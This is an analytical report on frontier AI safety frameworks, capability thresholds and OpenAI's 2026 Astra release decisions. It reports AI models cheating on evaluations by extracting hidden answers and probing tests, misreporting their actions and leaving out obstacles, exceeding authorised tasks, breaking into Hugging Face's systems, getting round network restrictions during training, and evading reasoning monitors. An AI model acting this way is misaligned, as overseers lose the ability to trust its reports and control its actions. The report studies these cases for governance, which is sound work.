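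### Capability thresholds and safeguards

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they intend to manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared these with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They recommend that a framework work as follows:

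1. The developer states how much risk it will accept, as a probability and severity of harm.
2. For each kind of harm, it chooses a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, and sets a threshold.
3. If a model reaches the threshold, its safeguards have to meet a matching standard.
4. If the safeguards fall short, the developer pauses development or release until they are good enough.

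A developer can still release a model that reaches a capability threshold, but the model's safeguards must then meet a higher standard, and the developer has to judge whether they do.

The published frameworks are much vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them, or wrote that the company "may consider" a pause. The scores measure only what companies have written, and one of the researchers co-wrote an earlier proposal that the criteria build on.

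OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines in words its threshold for Critical cyber capability, the highest level. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Applying the threshold requires deciding how many systems count as "many" and how well protected a "hardened" one must be.

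One of the AI self-improvement thresholds in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is numerical. A model can reach the Critical level by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI could therefore confirm that a model had met this criterion only after months of the acceleration the threshold is meant to guard against.

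In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers share capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Lower values are better. This would be a numeric limit, but two models with the same perplexity can behave differently once developers have trained them to carry out tasks. OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations and concedes that interpreting the standards will take "some degree of judgment".

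### One model, three estimates

A numeric limit is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. METR (2026), which tests frontier models, tried in June to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

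| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | With a limit of 50 hours | With a limit of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below | Below |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above | Below |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – | Above | Above |

The limits of 50 and 100 hours are invented, but any limit between 11.3 and 270 hours would give opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on how success is scored. Requiring the whole confidence interval to fall below the limit would not solve this, because the interval accounts for chance variation but not for disagreement about what counts as success. Under METR's standard scoring, the model would pass even this stricter rule with a limit of 50 hours.

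Neither counting every cheating run as a success nor counting every one as a failure is clearly right. A model that steals an answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the run as a success overstates its ability. But counting it as a failure lowers the estimate, which is the less cautious choice if the limit is meant to catch dangerous ability. Finding an exploit in a test environment also takes skill. METR adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so even a fixed scoring rule could give different results after a small change to the test.

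METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied instead on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. This judgement is reasonable, but an argument from the trend is weakest when a model departs from it, and pre-release tests should detect such departures.

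The check was also only partly independent. OpenAI had to approve METR's post and could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR reports that OpenAI's review did not change the conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

From August to November 2026, OpenAI made five announcements that show how differently a release decision can turn out:

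| Date in 2026 | Decision | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Restrict internal work on GPT-6 Astra because it might be Critical | Withheld verdict, with precautions |
| 1 September | Designate it Critical and plan a release with limited cyber access | Verbal threshold, then narrower scope |
| 28 September | Cancel the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Rejection under an unpublished standard |
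| 5 November | Release GPT-6 Cyber to vetted customers | Narrower scope |
| 17 November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | General release with safeguards |

In August, OpenAI concluded from early tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company then restricted the model's access to networks and tools, monitored its reasoning whenever it acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI thus abstained from deciding the capability level and used tighter security as the fallback. Like the Drift2Act method for responding to drift, it did not require proof of danger before acting.

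OpenAI has not published a rule for how much uncertainty means it "cannot rule out" a level. METR reached a verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol's capacity for self-improvement even though one of its intervals extended to 11,400 hours, while OpenAI withheld its verdict on GPT-6 Astra's cyber capabilities. Both decisions may have been right, but an outsider could not have predicted either from a stated limit on uncertainty.

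The verdict came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can exploit known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model had already seen some of the material, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert assessments, it took control of a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Generalising from these examples to "many" critical systems still required judgement. A numeric limit on ExploitBench would have been easier to check, but a score of 100 percent may reflect prior exposure to the material, and the test could not show whether a successor was more capable.

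OpenAI decided at the same time that its safeguards were good enough for release, though it initially limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The evidence for the safeguards included some numbers but no published pass mark. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker making 20 attempts would have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one past the model. OpenAI also uses classifiers and account monitoring to catch such attempts, so the refusal rate alone does not measure the risk of harm.

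Another test was based on an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56 percent of simulated tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If there were 50 tests, zero attempts would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8 percent. METR had also warned in June that if future models misbehaved much less in tests, they might have learned to evade detection. A test score can therefore improve because a model behaves better or because it hides misbehaviour better, which makes the score hard to use as a trigger for revision.

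After release, classifiers still check the model's reasoning and actions while it works, and stop activity that may be unauthorised. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the system may then prompt the user to review the action. For software that connects to the model directly, the task stops. This is abstention on a single output, and it also stops some legitimate work. Its value also depends on the fallback, because a user who wants the task finished may approve an action without looking closely.

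GPT-6 Cyber had a more restricted release. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that at first only selected customers doing authorised security work could use it. OpenAI's researchers used it to help develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. This ability can help attackers exploit flaws as well as help defenders fix them, so the release decision depended on who would have access.

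### Why GPT-6.1 Astra stayed unreleased

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of its behaviour rather than its capabilities. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

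The company has not published the standard it applied or the rates of these behaviours, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model missed a number set in advance or staff weighed the results together. One benefit was that the model was less likely to give up before finishing a task, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Training a model to persist through obstacles can also make it exceed limits on what it may do.

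Press reports differ on whether OpenAI rejected the model or delayed it. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI would not release the model. OpenAI later said it had postponed the release to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The best description may be that OpenAI rejected one version and kept working on the underlying model. About seven weeks later, it released GPT-6.2 Astra (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

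It is unclear how far GPT-6.2 Astra fixed the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card, its published report on a model's tests and risks. On most alignment tests, which check whether a model respects its users' intentions and limits, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1. The fault may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1, but without a published limit, outsiders cannot tell whether the new version met the original standard or the standard changed.

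The new version also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. An update can therefore weaken the signal used to decide when to abstain, so the monitors need retesting with each version, as a mammography cut-off does.

### Safety cases before and after release

A developer can also support a release with a safety case, as UL 4600 requires for driverless cars. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments used in safety cases for frontier models: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had that ability, and that it is unlikely to attempt harm.

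Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because doing so would require both expert-level stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an examination of this argument by six outside reviewers, who spent about four person-months on it. They found cases in which great damage had required no stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. They also cited a trading error that cost Knight Capital over $460 million, though this is below their own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

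The reviewers had to supply that definition because the safety case did not contain one. They also could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used the case when deciding to deploy the model. Their most useful recommendation for revision is that a safety case should state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. The argument is likely to expire because it depends on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers keep trying to improve.

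A decision made only at public release comes too late for some risks. The Hugging Face incident, for example, happened during an evaluation. On 20 September, a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions, and the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarises the company's account, which also describes safety cases that require evidence of good behaviour throughout training. A model withheld from public release can still pose risks, because staff may give it access to code and internal systems.

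### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses both uncertain risk estimates and later evidence. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a developer defines measurable risk levels based on capabilities and decides which are acceptable. It must then add a safety margin because the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may not have shown its full ability, and people may bypass the safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a margin based on the confidence interval from standard scoring would have been too small to cover the other two estimates. A developer therefore needs to allow for differences between scoring methods as well as for chance.

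The developer also has to describe foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. It must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously weakened those reasons. The Code's examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
- a change in how people use the model or connect it to other systems
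- a serious incident or near miss
- evidence that the original tests were less valid than they seemed

For the most capable models on the market, the Code also requires updates at least every six months, with some exceptions. Apart from this schedule, its triggers for revision are stated in words rather than numbers. METR's finding about cheating would fit the last example, since it cast doubt on a test's validity although the model had not changed. Someone would again have to judge whether the doubt was serious enough to reopen the assessment.

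### Where comparisons with medicine and driving fail

Hospitals and car companies also struggle with rare events, but they can usually count the outcomes they want to prevent, such as patient deaths. AI developers have no agreed definition of severe harm from AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also points out that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose models and that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to adapt them.

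There are also too few past releases to check a threshold. If a developer released ten models without a catastrophe, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the risk per release would still be 26 percent. That calculation assumes the ten models were equally dangerous, which they would not be, because each new model tends to be more capable. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents, but Stelling and colleagues argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible, which would leave no chance to learn from the first one.

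Frontier models are also replaced too quickly for slow evidence to accumulate. EuroSCORE was in use for 13 years before its successor appeared, so researchers had time to see its calibration fail. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks after its designation of GPT-6 Astra, with a rejected version in between. Evidence about one version's rare failures may arrive after most users have moved to another.

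### Firm limits against judgement

The case for treating fixed numbers as commitments is strong here because companies face competitive pressure at every release. OpenAI says its pause in September came at "a real competitive cost". Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, and several measured risk relative to competitors. If each company accepts slightly more risk because another has done so, standards can fall in small steps, as in bio-creep. Publishing an absolute limit would make each of these steps visible.

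Vague wording also makes commitments hard to enforce. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what would count as a violation is unclear. A company that publishes a firm numerical limit takes on more legal risk than one that promises to act "as appropriate", so such a law could discourage precise limits unless it also requires them.

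The argument for using judgement instead of fixed limits is that nobody yet knows which limits to set. A limit on time horizon would have required a decision based on a measurement that METR did not trust, and a limit on cyber capability might not have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, whose faults were in its behaviour. Judgement led to caution in that case, but the public hears mostly about decisions that companies choose to announce, and a company is less likely to announce that it overlooked a bad result.

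Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that hurried work and AI-generated documents can produce a convincing safety case that nobody fully understands. To open judgement to examination, they propose that decision-makers state what they do and do not understand, then answer questions that test whether they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. The researchers tried the method on two scenarios but have not yet tested the questions on decision-makers.

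A developer could also decide in advance how to respond if a measurement fails, even without knowing the right capability limit. If reasonable ways of scoring a test give results on both sides of a threshold, it could commit to applying the stricter safeguards until better evidence arrives. With a limit of 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have triggered that rule. The rule would restrict some harmless models, but it would stop the developer from choosing a scoring method after seeing which one allowed the release.
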